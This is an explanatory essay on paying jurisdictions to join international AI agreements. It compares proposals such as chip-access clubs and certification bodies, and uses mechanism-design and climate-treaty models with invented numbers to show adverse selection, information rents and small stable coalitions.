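# Who Joins When Jurisdictions Are Paid to Enter AI Agreements

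## What does a jurisdiction trade when it is paid to join an AI agreement?

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) set common rules for how governments oversee the development, sale and security of AI systems. No authority can force a sovereign government to accept these rules, and following them means giving something up, so several proposals since 2023 and some deals that governments have signed since 2025 offer members a reward. The reward may be advanced chips, cloud computing, access to AI models or money. Chips are the most common reward because the largest AI systems need enormous amounts of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run them), and companies in a few countries make nearly all the best chips.

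O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies open a club to most states willing to follow its rules. Each member would regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) on its own territory to a common safety standard. It would also help keep high-risk systems away from non-members, partly by requiring developers to protect their models from theft. In return, it would keep its access to frontier hardware and software and receive a share of AI's benefits in whatever form suited it. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to the chips.

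A small, rich democracy that already has much the same safety rules and hosts no company that trains frontier models would sign at once and change nothing. A government that has been courting AI companies with light regulation would have to give up part of its pitch to investors, so it would want a lot in return. A government that has its own chip industry, or can buy from a rival supplier, could turn the offer down and lose little. This order of willingness is roughly the reverse of what the sponsors would choose if they wanted to change how governments oversee dangerous AI.

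The US government has already tried rationing chips by country. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into close allies with almost no restrictions, embargoed states and a large group in between. The Trump administration soon signalled that it would repeal the rule.

### The joining condition

A *jurisdiction* is any government that can make and enforce rules on its territory: a country, a bloc such as the European Union, or a state within a federation. A *side payment* is anything of value, in money or in kind, that a jurisdiction receives for joining or complying with an agreement. The *payer* is the government, group or fund that offers it.

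The *baseline* is what the jurisdiction would have done without the agreement. The *compliance cost* is what it gives up by following the rules instead of its baseline. A government that already follows the rules therefore has a compliance cost of about zero, however strict the rules are. The EU's AI Act already singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic steps in training), so the EU's compliance cost would be very low under an agreement with the same threshold and similar duties. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. With a threshold near the bottom of that range, even the EU would have to regulate many more models than it does now.

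Last comes the *outside option*, which is what the jurisdiction gets if it stays out, including any deal with a rival payer. Write *p* for the side payment, *b* for the other benefits of membership, *c* for the compliance cost and *u* for the outside option, each as the government itself values it. The jurisdiction joins if

*p* + *b* − *c* ≥ *u*

or, rearranged, if *p* ≥ *c* + *u* − *b*. The right-hand side is the smallest payment that will do.

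If an agreement makes AI safer everywhere, non-members enjoy the extra safety too. It therefore appears on both sides of the condition for joining and cancels, apart from whatever the jurisdiction's own compliance adds. This makes global safety a rather poor reason for a jurisdiction to take on the burdens of joining, even though it is a good reason to want the treaty to exist.

The payer can change more than *p*. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than firms, and the scheme would change nearly every term. The organisation would monitor AI firms for governments that lack the capacity, which lowers *c* by sparing them the expense of building and updating a technical agency. Certified states would trade AI products freely with one another, which raises *b*. They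 would also refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to sell those jurisdictions chips, which lowers *u*. Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of international standards.

A gift of chips to members and a ban on chips for everyone else add to the calculated incentive to join in the same way, but they affect the recipient differently. A government that accepts a gift is better off than before the agreement, while one that used to buy chips freely and must now accept rules to keep buying them may join and still be worse off. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, answers this objection by noting that US export controls already restrict the chip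 trade, so an agreement at least offers a way back in. That is a fair answer for a country that the controls already shut out, such as China, but a weaker one for a country that could still buy chips.

A chip ban must also put outsiders at a disadvantage. Belfield argues that it would, because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months, so an outsider cannot rely on a stockpile for long. This holds only while the payer and its allies control the chip supply.

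### Paying for no change, and missing the change that matters

*Additionality* is the part of a member's conduct that differs from its baseline because of the agreement. A payer can get this wrong by paying members that change nothing. It can also lose the jurisdictions whose change is worth most. A jurisdiction that stays out although its joining would be valuable is a *holdout*. (Not every absentee is one: an agreement may work perfectly well without a country that has no large data centres.)

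The joining condition explains why these failures often occur together. Governments with the least to change have the lowest compliance cost, so a flat offer attracts them first. The payer cannot tell which governments these are, so its offer draws mainly those from whom it gains least, a problem called *adverse selection*. Either failure can still occur alone, as an example with invented numbers shows.

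Suppose *b* and *u* cancel for three jurisdictions, so that each joins whenever the payment covers its compliance cost. Jurisdiction A already does everything the rules require, so its cost is 0 and its membership is worth 0 to the payer. B would have to write and enforce new rules at a cost of 6, and the payer values that change at 10. C plans a large build-out with no oversight. Supervising it properly would cost C 40 and be worth 100 to the payer.

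An offer of 8 to all comers brings in A and B. The payer spends 16 for change worth 10, because it pays A for changing nothing and fails to attract C. If it raises the offer to 40, everybody joins. Full membership would look good in a communiqué, but the payer now spends 120 for change worth 110, which is worse than making no offer. A collects 40 for changing nothing, and B collects 34 more than its cost. If the payer can tell that A needs no inducement and offers 8 to B alone, it avoids paying for no change, but the agreement captures only 10 out of a possible 110. With full knowledge, the payer would give 6 to B and 40 to C, and get the whole 110 for 46.

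The number of members is therefore a poor measure of an agreement's value. The payer loses most on the agreement that every jurisdiction joins, while the agreement with a single member makes a small profit but leaves the largest danger unchanged.

A government that intends to sign and then enforce nothing also has no compliance cost, so a flat offer attracts it and A equally. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would partly address this by assessing whether a jurisdiction can reliably enforce its rules, as well as whether it has adopted them.

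Whether the payment to A is a waste also depends on what the payer wanted. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists economic development and technological self-determination, alongside diplomatic reasons, for sharing AI's gains. A payer with those first two aims might be content to fund a poor country whose regulation never changes, but it should not count the money as spending on safety.

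### What the proposals put on the table

The most demanding proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It calls for the United States and China to lead a halt on progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. The terms of the five proposals compare as follows.

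| Proposal | What members get | What members must do | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Subsidised use of AI models, capacity to run them, help building expertise, cash | Regulate frontier AI at home; help keep high-risk systems from non-members | Advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing, high-risk models |
| Trager and colleagues | Trade in AI products with certified states, monitoring as a service, shared safe AI technology | License frontier models, AI firms and large data centres | Markets for their AI products; possibly chips |
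| Belfield | The right to import state-of-the-art chips in quantity | Keep an international agency's safeguards; track chips | Those chips, until they comply |
| Dennis and colleagues | Compute, data and training; access to AI systems; a share of the proceeds | Join whichever safety agreement the payer attaches | The shared benefits |
| Scher and colleagues | Security, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Cap AI training, submit chips to monitoring, restrict research | Chips and chipmaking equipment; possibly trade and visas |

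Dennis and colleagues set out a menu of options, while the other papers each describe a particular regime, so the row for their paper depends on what a payer chooses. Their menu does show that the form of payment matters. A payer can scale cloud computing up or down, or withdraw it, but cash is worth more to many recipients because they can spend it on anything.

The proposals differ far more in their demands than in their rewards. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring developers to have a licence above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues suggest banning all training above that level, and their coalition would have to approve and monitor any training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A government with a frontier AI industry would give up a great deal by complying with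 these rules, and access to infrastructure for permitted uses will not make up for it.

Scher and colleagues think governments will sign once they understand the danger, and would use sanctions only against those that still refuse. They also concede that the political will does not yet exist. Fear of extinction is probably a stronger reason to sign for the United States or China, without which the agreement would fail, than for a small state that is protected whether it signs or not.

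### Who would decline?

All five proposals address what a jurisdiction gives up by joining, some only briefly. Dennis and colleagues observe that states with less advanced AI sectors may stay out if they fear that the rules would hold back a domestic industry. Even countries without AI companies would therefore have something to lose, because they would give up the industry they hope to build. Such governments may also doubt that the payment will arrive. Rich countries have a longstanding target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023. A finance minister who remembers this will lower their estimate of *p*, the probability of being paid.

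O'Keefe worries more that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. The benefits of joining would therefore have to be generous, and O'Keefe would give the likely recipients a leading part in designing them. Generous benefits are also risky, because a recipient could accept chips and models, then leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe accepts that if China builds an independent chip industry, China's absence from the agreement would seriously weaken the scheme.

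Belfield says that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import many advanced chips, do not yet have effective frontier regulation, and could object to limits. Belfield also considers a country that becomes a "compute haven", offering freedom from AI rules much as a tax haven offers freedom from tax. The answer is to cut off that country's chips, which again would work only if nobody else supplied them.

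Trager and colleagues see powerful states as the difficult cases, because these states may refuse to take part unless they have real influence over decisions. Weighted votes or permanent board seats could keep them in, and these count towards *b* in the joining condition. A small founding group might also help, because it gives its members something to fall back on if wider talks fail. Trager and colleagues would let the organisation make certification depend on a state writing the trade restrictions into its own law. This is one of the scheme's stronger features, because each member then helps to penalise outsiders by default, but it carries a risk that if a key market left, others might follow.

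Nearly all these remarks concern governments that refuse. The proposals contain less about governments that accept and change nothing. Dennis and colleagues come closest when they warn that benefit sharing may prove redundant, since markets already spread AI widely and prices keep falling. Their warning is about the benefit rather than the recipient's conduct, but a government that can soon buy the same model access cheaply will not change much policy to get it free. O'Keefe would admit most states that are willing to abide by the package, and the first to join will be those that give up nothing by complying.

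## Who accepts an offer when costs differ and are private?

Suppose a payer offers five jurisdictions the same payment because it cannot see their compliance costs. None has an outside option yet, so each joins if the payment covers its cost. The numbers are invented, and the cuts in risk add up to 100.

| Jurisdiction | Compliance cost | Cut in risk if it complies |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
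| F | 4 | 5 |
| G | 20 | 30 |
| H | 100 | 64 |

An offer of 5 attracts D, E and F. The payer spends 15, gains three of the five jurisdictions as members, and removes 6 of the 100 units of risk. It must offer 20 to attract G and 100 to attract H. Each time, the members that would have joined for less also get the higher payment.

| Offer to each | Members | Payer spends | Members' true costs | Risk removed |
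|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | D, E, F | 15 | 5 | 6 |
| 20 | D, E, F, G | 80 | 25 | 36 |
| 100 | All five | 500 | 125 | 100 |

Full membership costs the payer 500, although the jurisdictions' true costs add up to only 125. The other 375 is *information rent*, the amount jurisdictions collect above their true costs because the payer does not know those costs.

These rents can keep the most dangerous jurisdiction out even when the payer makes no mistakes. Raising the offer from 20 to 100 adds only H and costs an extra 420. H receives 100 of this, and the other 320 goes to four governments that would have joined for 20. If the payer values each unit of risk removed at 4, H's compliance is worth 256 and would cost H only 100, so a payment between those amounts would benefit both. But the payer does best by offering 20 and leaving H out, because offering 100 to everyone would cost more than the whole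 agreement is worth to it.

### When the cheapest members are the most valuable

In this example cost and risk rise together, with a correlation of 0.96. If the costs stay the same but the risk is redistributed so that E's compliance would remove 64 units, F's 30, G's 5 and H's 1, the correlation falls to −0.45. An offer of 5 still attracts the same three members for a total of 15, but it now removes 94 units of risk instead of 6, so selection is favourable.

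The early literature on environmental agreements mostly dealt with this more favourable case. *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (Kerr 1995) models a group of committed "core" countries that want to bring in a reluctant one, with the ozone treaty as the running example. Kerr argued that reluctant countries could often cut pollution more cheaply than the core, because most had not yet acted on the problem, their production was inefficient, and they would be replacing much of their equipment anyway. The cheapest countries to pay were therefore the ones the core most wanted.

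An AI agreement might have some members like this, such as a government that hosts large data centres and is willing to supervise them but lacks the inspectors. Providing inspectors would cost little and change a lot. By contrast, a government that courts AI developers with light rules faces a compliance cost that grows with every developer it attracts. As a rough rule, selection is favourable where governments fail to act because they lack capacity, and adverse where they do so because they benefit from inaction.

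Kerr also assumed that the pollutant spreads evenly around the world, so it does not matter who reduces it. This assumption fits ozone-depleting chemicals and carbon dioxide well, but it fits AI risk poorly. A ton of carbon dioxide cut in one country offsets a ton emitted in another, whereas strict supervision in a country with no frontier developers does nothing about a careless developer elsewhere. The climate results below are therefore a reliable guide to how private information affects a bargain, but a less reliable guide to whether the resulting bargain is good enough.

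The payer can also change what it pays for. If it offers the original five jurisdictions about 1.56 for each unit of risk removed, rather than a fixed sum for each signature, H just breaks even, everyone else joins too, and the total payment falls from 500 to about 156. D gets no money because it changes nothing. But the payer would have to know how far each member had reduced risk from its baseline, and a government that expects to be paid by results has a reason to make its baseline look riskier. It is easier to observe how strict a member's rules are and how well it enforces them.

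### Letting governments choose from a menu

A payer can do better than a single offer by publishing a *menu* of packages, each combining an obligation with a payment, and letting each government choose one. Economists call the study of such schemes *mechanism design*.

Suppose the payer values the stringency *q* of a member's rules at 10*q* − *q*²/2, so each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. Half of all governments bear a cost of 1 per unit of stringency (the low-cost type) and half bear a cost of 3 (the high-cost type). Each government knows its own type, but the payer knows only that the two types are equally likely.

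If the payer could see costs, it would ask each government for more stringency until one more unit was worth no more than it cost. An extra unit is worth 10 − *q*, so the payer would ask a low-cost government for *q* = 9 and pay it 9, and ask a high-cost government for *q* = 7 and pay it 21. These payments would just cover the governments' costs. The payer's net gain would be 40.5 from a low-cost government and 24.5 from a high-cost one, or 32.5 on average.

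These packages fail if the payer has to offer both to every government. A low-cost government that takes the package meant for it does 9 units of work, is paid 9, and keeps nothing after its costs. If it takes the other package, it does 7 units of work, is paid 21, and keeps 14. It will therefore claim that its domestic politics make its costs high, and take the second package.

A workable menu must meet two conditions. The *participation constraint* requires the joining condition to hold for each type. *Incentive compatibility* requires each type to do at least as well with the package meant for it as with the other. The payer could meet both by keeping the stringency levels unchanged and raising the low-cost type's payment from 9 to 23, but the following menu is cheaper.

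| Package meant for | Stringency asked | Payment | Cost to that type | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost type | 9 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| High-cost type | 5 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

A low-cost government would also keep 10 by taking the smaller package (15 minus a cost of 5), so it gains nothing by pretending to have high costs. A high-cost government would lose 8 by taking the larger one. The payer's average gain is 26.5, which is 6 less than if it knew the governments' costs. The difference consists of 5 in information rent and 1 lost to weaker rules.

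The payer reduces its request to the high-cost type from 7 units to 5 to limit what it must pay the low-cost type, even though a seventh unit is worth more to the payer than it costs a high-cost government. A low-cost government saves 2 on every unit in the high-cost package, so the payer must leave it a rent of 2 for each unit it asks of the high-cost type. Cutting that request from 7 to 6 loses the payer 0.5 whenever it meets a high-cost government and saves it 2 whenever it meets a low-cost one. Cutting from 6 to 5 loses 1.5 and again saves 2, so it is still worthwhile. Cutting to 4 would lose 2.5 to save 2, so the payer stops at 5.

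Kerr derives the same pattern for a whole range of possible costs. Only the lowest-cost country does the efficient amount. Every other country does less, and the highest-cost country receives no surplus. This is acceptable to a payer if the low-cost countries are also the valuable ones. But if the high-cost governments are the ones with frontier developers, the standard remedy for private information relaxes the rules where the payer most wants them to be strict.

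The best offer also depends on the mix of governments. If only a fifth of them had low costs, the payer would ask the high-cost type for 6.5, close to the ideal 7, because it would seldom have to pay the rent. If more than seven in nine had low costs, it would drop the high-cost package and deal only with low-cost governments. The second case could well apply to an open invitation to join an AI agreement, because most countries have little or no frontier AI industry to restrain.

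### When a rival makes an offer to one type only

So far every government gets zero if it stays out. Now suppose that only the high-cost type has an outside option worth *R*, perhaps a chip deal with a rival supplier. The payer must raise the payment for the small package from 15 to 15 + *R*. But a low-cost government can take that package too, so the payer must also raise the low-cost type's payment from 19 to 19 + *R*. The payer therefore pays every government *R* extra, although only half of them have the outside option.

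The payer's expected gain falls to 26.5 − *R*. It could instead offer 9 for *q* = 9, which only low-cost governments will take. This earns 40.5 half of the time, or 20.25 on average, so the payer does better by leaving out the high-cost type once *R* exceeds 6.25. If it could recognise that type, it would keep outbidding the rival until *R* reached 24.5. For any rival offer between 6.25 and 24.5, an agreement would make both the payer and the high-cost government better off, and they fail to reach one only because the payer cannot tell which governments need the extra money.

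This cutoff depends heavily on how much the payer values the high-cost type's stringency. Suppose the payer values it twice as much as before, because the frontier developers are in high-cost jurisdictions. It would then ask that type for *q* = 7.5 rather than 5, and would keep it in the agreement until *R* passed about 28. With full information, it would ask for 8.5 and keep the type in until *R* reached about 72. Valuing the type more therefore brings the payer closer to the ideal level of stringency and makes it keep bidding against much stronger rival offers, but it still gives up too early if the rival offer is strong enough.

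An outside option can make the agreement stricter or leave it without the members that matter, depending on who holds the option. If only the low-cost type had one, any value up to 10 would cost the payer nothing extra, since that type already collects a rent of 10. If the option were worth 12, the payer would have to leave the low-cost type 12 in any case, so it might as well ask the high-cost type for 6 instead of 5.

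The pattern is less regular with more than two types. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, characterised the best contract when the value of staying out depends on the recipient's type. In the textbook model, rents rise steadily as costs fall. Jullien showed that this need not hold once outside options vary, and that types in the middle of the range may get no rent or drop out entirely. A government with moderate compliance costs could therefore be the one that stays out, if a rival makes it a strong offer and governments with lower or higher costs have weaker alternatives. The abstract of a working paper with the same title lists among its applications a seller whose customers can bypass it and buy elsewhere, which is close to the position of a payer that no longer controls the chip supply.

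### Signing before anyone knows the costs

Private information causes problems because governments already know their costs when they sign. Kerr's main recommendation is to sign earlier, before governments learn their costs.

In the two-type example, suppose a government does not yet know which type it will be. The payer can offer the ideal stringency levels, paying 23 for *q* = 9 and 21 for *q* = 7, and charge every government 7 to enter. A low-cost government will later earn a rent of 14 and a high-cost one nothing, so the expected rent is 7, which equals the entry fee. The payer gets its full-information gain of 32.5. Because the fee recovers the rents on average, the payer no longer has to weaken the high-cost type's rules to reduce them.

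However, a government that later turns out to have high costs ends up 7 worse off than if it had never signed. It will still comply, because it has already paid the fee and the payment of 21 covers its remaining costs. But Kerr doubted that poor countries would agree to pay rich ones a large sum up front in return for uncertain money later. Kerr treated the obligations that developing countries accepted in the ozone treaty as the nearest real equivalent of a fee. Those countries agreed to controls that would apply only after a ten-year grace period. Such a promise is much weaker than cash, because a government can break it after it learns its costs.

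Countries also differ in how well they can predict their costs. Kerr showed that the core can design a contract that only countries with more predictable costs will accept, much as an insurer can design a policy that deters risky customers. This would make compliance steadier, but an AI agreement might lose important members as a result. A government whose AI industry could either fail or reach the frontier is hard to predict, and it may be the kind of member the agreement most needs.

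### Certifying costs before the talks

If governments already know their own costs, they could try to make those costs known to each other. *Environmental agreements under asymmetric information* (Slechten) models two countries that can let an international agency establish and certify their costs before negotiations begin. The model draws on the 1979 convention on air pollution, which set up monitoring and shared research long before it led to targets.

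In the model, each country receives half of the total benefit from both countries' efforts, and each country's efficiency level determines its cost of acting. There is no outside donor, so any transfer to one country must come from the other. Slechten proved that without certification the two can reach the fully efficient agreement only if the most efficient possible country is at most twice as efficient as the least efficient one. With a wider range, the rents needed to get low-cost countries to report their costs truthfully use up so much of the surplus that too little remains to keep high-cost countries in.

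Even in that case, the countries are mostly unwilling to certify their costs, because a country that does so gives up its chance of a rent. Each would rather the other certified. Both agree to certify only when the spread is at least 93% of the average, which means that the best possible type is about 27 times as efficient as the worst. Uncertainty is then so damaging, and a rent so unlikely, that both value certainty more than the chance of a rent. When the ratio is between two and about 22, neither country certifies and the efficient agreement remains out of reach. Between about 22 and 27, one may certify while the other does not.

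This rather discouraging result depends heavily on timing. In the main model, countries decide about certification before they know their own costs. Slechten also analyzed a simplified version in which countries already know their costs. In that version, countries with any level of costs accept certification once the spread exceeds 40% of the average, a ratio of highest to lowest cost of only about 2.3. A country with high costs has no reason to hide them, so the other side infers that a country that refuses has low costs and offers it less.

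The simplified version seems closer to AI negotiations, since a government usually knows more about its own industry and legislature than outsiders do. But an agency may not be able to certify the costs Slechten describes, because they include political ones, and no scientific body can measure the strength of a parliamentary revolt the way it can measure sulphur emissions. Slechten also considered imperfect certification, in which the agency can establish only whether a country's efficiency is above or below average. Countries accept this more readily because they reveal less, but it does not always make the efficient agreement possible.

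### Members that pay to change nothing

In *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013) conclude that an agreement that cannot afford to make high-cost countries act should let them in, ask them to change nothing, and charge them for joining. Their model has a very large number of countries and no outside donor. Part of the benefit of each country's effort stays in that country, and the rest goes to everyone.

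They show that a menu with two options comes close to the best possible scheme. A country that chooses the flat option carries on as usual and pays a fixed contribution into a green fund. A country that chooses the incentive option pays a larger contribution but receives a subsidy for each unit of effort, equal to the benefit the effort brings to others. Low-cost countries choose the incentive option and cut their emissions by the efficient amount. High-cost countries choose the flat option, and their contributions help pay for the subsidies.

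A high-cost country is willing to pay because it benefits from the others' efforts, and because the model assumes that the entire agreement collapses if any country refuses to join. Martimort and Sand-Zantman find that without this threat, the only feasible outcome is business as usual. The result therefore depends on a strong assumption, since the other members would often prefer to continue if only one country refused.

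The number of passive members can be large. In a simulation with efficiency spread evenly between 1 and 2, 30% of countries take the flat option when 65% of the benefit of effort stays at home. When 85% stays at home, 70% of countries take it. The paper's formulas imply that the menu secures about 77% of the possible gain from full cooperation in the first case and only about 37% in the second. (The total gain is also smaller in the second case, because countries that keep most of the benefit already do most of the work unprompted.)

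This division of labour makes sense for carbon dioxide, because a country that does not cut its own emissions can pay for cuts elsewhere. But it could work badly for AI, because the governments with the highest compliance costs may also host the riskiest developers. In that case, every country could join and the fund could have plenty of money while those developers carried on as before.

A permit market does not avoid the problem. In a companion paper, *Solving the Global Warming Problem*, Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2012) gave every country the same initial duty to cut emissions and let countries trade these duties. Trade gives each country the right incentive to act, but high-cost countries must either make their cuts or pay others to make them, and some would rather stay out. With the same spread of efficiency from 1 to 2, the market can be efficient and keep every country in only if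 no more than half of the benefit of effort stays in the country that makes it. Above that level, the payer has to set the subsidy below the market price, which weakens the incentive to act but lowers the contributions that would otherwise keep high-cost countries out.

A payer can also bargain with its own emissions. Helm and Wirl (2014), in *The principal–agent model with multilateral externalities*, studied a payer that does not know how much another country is willing to pay for lower emissions. In the best contract, the payer adjusts both the subsidy and its own emissions. Sometimes the subsidy is negative, so the other country cuts its emissions and also pays the payer. Helm and Wirl (2016), in *Climate Policies with Private Information*, found that total emissions always fall when the payer commits to cuts before the talks. This contradicts an influential earlier result, from a model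 without private information, that going first can backfire.

An AI power could likewise offer to restrain its own developers, and a government that fears an AI race might value this more than a shipment of chips. The analogy with emissions cuts is loose, because a country that cuts its emissions does not give its neighbour a military advantage, and fear of giving a rival such an advantage is one of the main reasons governments hesitate to restrain AI.

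### Are the costs really hidden?

All these results depend on the payer not knowing something, and it is worth asking what that would be in the case of AI.

A payer can get a fair idea of which jurisdictions could host dangerous AI development, because frontier training needs very large data centres and electricity connections, which are hard to hide from satellites or grid operators. But the payer will miss some smuggled chips, and it may not know who is renting a data centre from abroad or what they are running on it.

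But a jurisdiction's compute mainly indicates what its compliance is worth, and much less what compliance would cost. Suppose the payer in the five-jurisdiction example can see the cuts in risk but not the costs. It can ignore D and negotiate with H separately, so that paying H 100 no longer means paying E and F 100 as well. This removes most of the 375 in rents and makes the payer far less likely to pay members that change nothing. But H can still insist that it needs 200, and it knows that the payer considers it the most important of the five, so the payer may not get a good price.

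The payer may also know each country's costs but be unable to base its offers on them. Martimort and Sand-Zantman note that their analysis applies even when all countries' costs are known to everyone, provided that the agreement has to treat all countries alike. They cite the Bush administration's complaint that the Kyoto climate treaty was unfair to industrialised countries. An AI club that openly paid more to the governments with the laxest rules would have to justify this to its stricter members, and might well make a uniform offer instead. It would then face adverse selection even though it knew each government's costs.

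Political costs are much harder to observe. Martimort and Sand-Zantman point out that economists have many estimates of what it costs different countries to cut pollution, but far less information about the political costs. The same is probably true of AI. A government can blame a hostile legislature, a powerful AI company or an approaching election, and even an inspector with full access to its data centres could not prove it wrong.

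A government's past conduct is better evidence of its costs. Kerr observes that when the United States banned aerosols in 1978 out of concern for the ozone layer, it revealed both how much it cared and something about the cost of giving up one use of the chemicals. By the same logic, a government that has already passed demanding AI rules has shown that it can bear the cost of them. But governments can anticipate this inference. If acting early suggests that a country's costs are low and so reduces its later payment, the country has a reason to wait. Kerr notes that countries in repeated negotiations will withhold information to avoid such a loss. An offer that rewards only new measures could therefore delay measures that some governments would have taken without it.

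A government does not always know its own political costs either. It may lose the next election, and few governments can confidently predict how much their AI industry will be worth in five years. This shared uncertainty strengthens the case for Kerr's early contract, in which governments accept obligations before they know whether those obligations will be expensive. Kerr urged climate negotiators to do this in 1995, while countries' knowledge of their costs was still fairly equal. Governments may have less time to do it for AI, because a government learns a great deal about its compliance cost when a frontier developer applies to build there.

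## Does each new member make the next one less willing to join?

In the examples so far, each government has weighed its own costs against the payment without considering who else has signed. But the benefits of membership (*b* in the joining condition) and the outside option (*u*) both change as others join. If a new member adds more to *u* than to *b*, the next government needs a larger payment than the last one did. If it adds more to *b*, the payments can shrink and eventually stop.

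### Why stable agreements tend to be small

Economists call an agreement *stable* when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, assuming everyone else's choice stays the same. They took the idea from the study of cartels, where each firm wants the others to keep prices high while it undercuts them. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, distinguish stability from profitability, which requires only that every member does better than it would with no agreement. A profitable agreement can easily be unstable, because a member may do better still by leaving and benefiting from the others' efforts.

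*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) gives a short derivation of the field's best-known result. Suppose all countries are identical, each unit of effort benefits every country equally, and the cost of effort rises with its square. When *m* countries form an agreement, each makes an extra effort proportional to *m* − 1, because it now counts the benefit to the *m* − 1 other members. In suitable units, a member's payoff is then ½(*m* − 1)². A country that leaves makes no extra effort and gets (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2), because each of the *m* − 1 remaining members cuts its extra effort to *m* − 2.

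With three members, staying and leaving are both worth 2. With four, staying is worth 4.5 and leaving is worth 6, and with ten the figures are 40.5 and 72. So at most three countries will stay in the agreement, no matter how many there are in the world. This limit doesn't depend on how severe the problem is or how cheap it is to solve, because both raise the value of staying and leaving in the same proportion.

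The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) used an early model by the economist Scott Barrett to show how little such an agreement achieves. With ten identical countries and no cooperation, total welfare is 38,000. The stable agreement of three countries raises it to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the agreement achieves about 12% of the possible gain. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) also found that stable agreements exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries.

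The number three depends on the assumed shapes of the costs and benefits. FAO lists other versions of the model in which the stable number is zero, two, or anything up to full membership. A more robust conclusion is that a large agreement is stable mainly when it has little to achieve. Real treaties often have far more than three members, which is compatible with the theory because members have little reason to leave a treaty that requires little of them.

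### Ten countries, with and without payments

Suppose each of ten identical countries can choose whether to carry out one act of restraint. The act costs the country 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. A country acting alone would lose 1.5, so without an agreement no country acts.

Members of an agreement choose what is best for them jointly. With two members, each act would bring the pair 2 and cost 2.5, so neither acts. With three members, each act brings the group 3, so all three act and each gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would stop acting and the leaver would get nothing, so all three stay. The seven outsiders each get 3 without acting. If one joined, it would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 instead, so they all stay out.

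In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) proved that the stable number of members in games of this form is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. That ratio is 2.5 here, so the stable number is three. He also gave an example in which 150 countries can all cooperate, but only because each act costs 149, which makes full cooperation worth just 1 to each country. If the act cost 2.5, full cooperation would be worth 147.5 to each, but only three countries would act.

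Now suppose members can pay outsiders to act. An outsider loses 1.5 by acting, so a payment of 1.5 is just enough to persuade it. Two members will pay this because each act they buy brings them a combined benefit of 2. They pay all eight outsiders, at a total cost of 12, or 6 each. Each member gets 8 in benefits, for a net gain of 2. Neither leaves, because if one did, the other would have to pay 1.5 for a benefit of 1, so the payments would stop and both would get nothing.

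A group of three payers would do better than a group of two, but it would not last. The three would act and pay the other seven countries to act, so all ten would act. Each payer would get 10 − 2.5 − 3.5 = 4. But if one payer left, the remaining two would pay it to act, and it would get 8 − 2.5 + 1.5 = 7. The group would therefore shrink back to two.

| | No payments | Payments to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
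| Members | 3 | 2 |
| Countries that act | 3 | 8 |
| Payoff of each member | 0.5 | 2 |
| Payoff of each outsider | 3 | 7 |
| Total payoff (75 if all act) | 22.5 | 60 |

Payments do a lot of good here, but they also reward waiting. Outsiders were already 2.5 better off than members, and the payments widen that gap to 5. Every country would rather be one of the eight than one of the two that pay, and the model does not determine which two those will be.

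If the three original members could commit to keep acting and paying, they would solve this problem. They would spend 10.5 on the other seven, get 4 each, and secure restraint by all ten. Carraro and Siniscalco similarly argued in 1993 that countries can enlarge an agreement with transfers they finance themselves, even to full membership, but only with some form of commitment. Sovereign governments find such promises hard to make because the payers have the most to gain from breaking them.

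The two payers also do not act themselves. They pay others for restraint instead, because an act by either payer would bring the pair 2 but cost 2.5. At higher costs, this behavior reverses the overall result.

| Cost of acting | Countries that act without payments | Payers | Countries that act with payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 8 | 2 |

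In the last row, eight countries do nothing themselves and pay two others 7.5 each to act, whereas nine would have acted if payments had been impossible. The example shows how the option to pay can undermine an agreement that would otherwise have worked. A treaty in which most members only pay would be hard to defend in public, but a government with frontier AI developers might well prefer funding restraint abroad to imposing it at home.

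### When the prospect of payment raises emissions

Hoel and Schneider (1997) reached a similar result in a different way in *Incentives to Participate in an International Environmental Agreement*. In their model, each country chooses how much to emit, and a country that stays outside the agreement suffers a loss, such as embarrassment at breaking a norm or exclusion from trade deals. This loss grows with the number of members. In their numerical example, the last country left outside suffers a loss equal to almost half the output it would give up by signing.

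With 100 countries and no payments, this pressure is enough to keep 54 in the agreement. When Hoel and Schneider let signatories pay the others to cut their emissions, with each payment just covering the recipient's loss, membership falls to three. With ten countries, payments reduce membership from nine to six. With eight or fewer, every country signs with or without payments.

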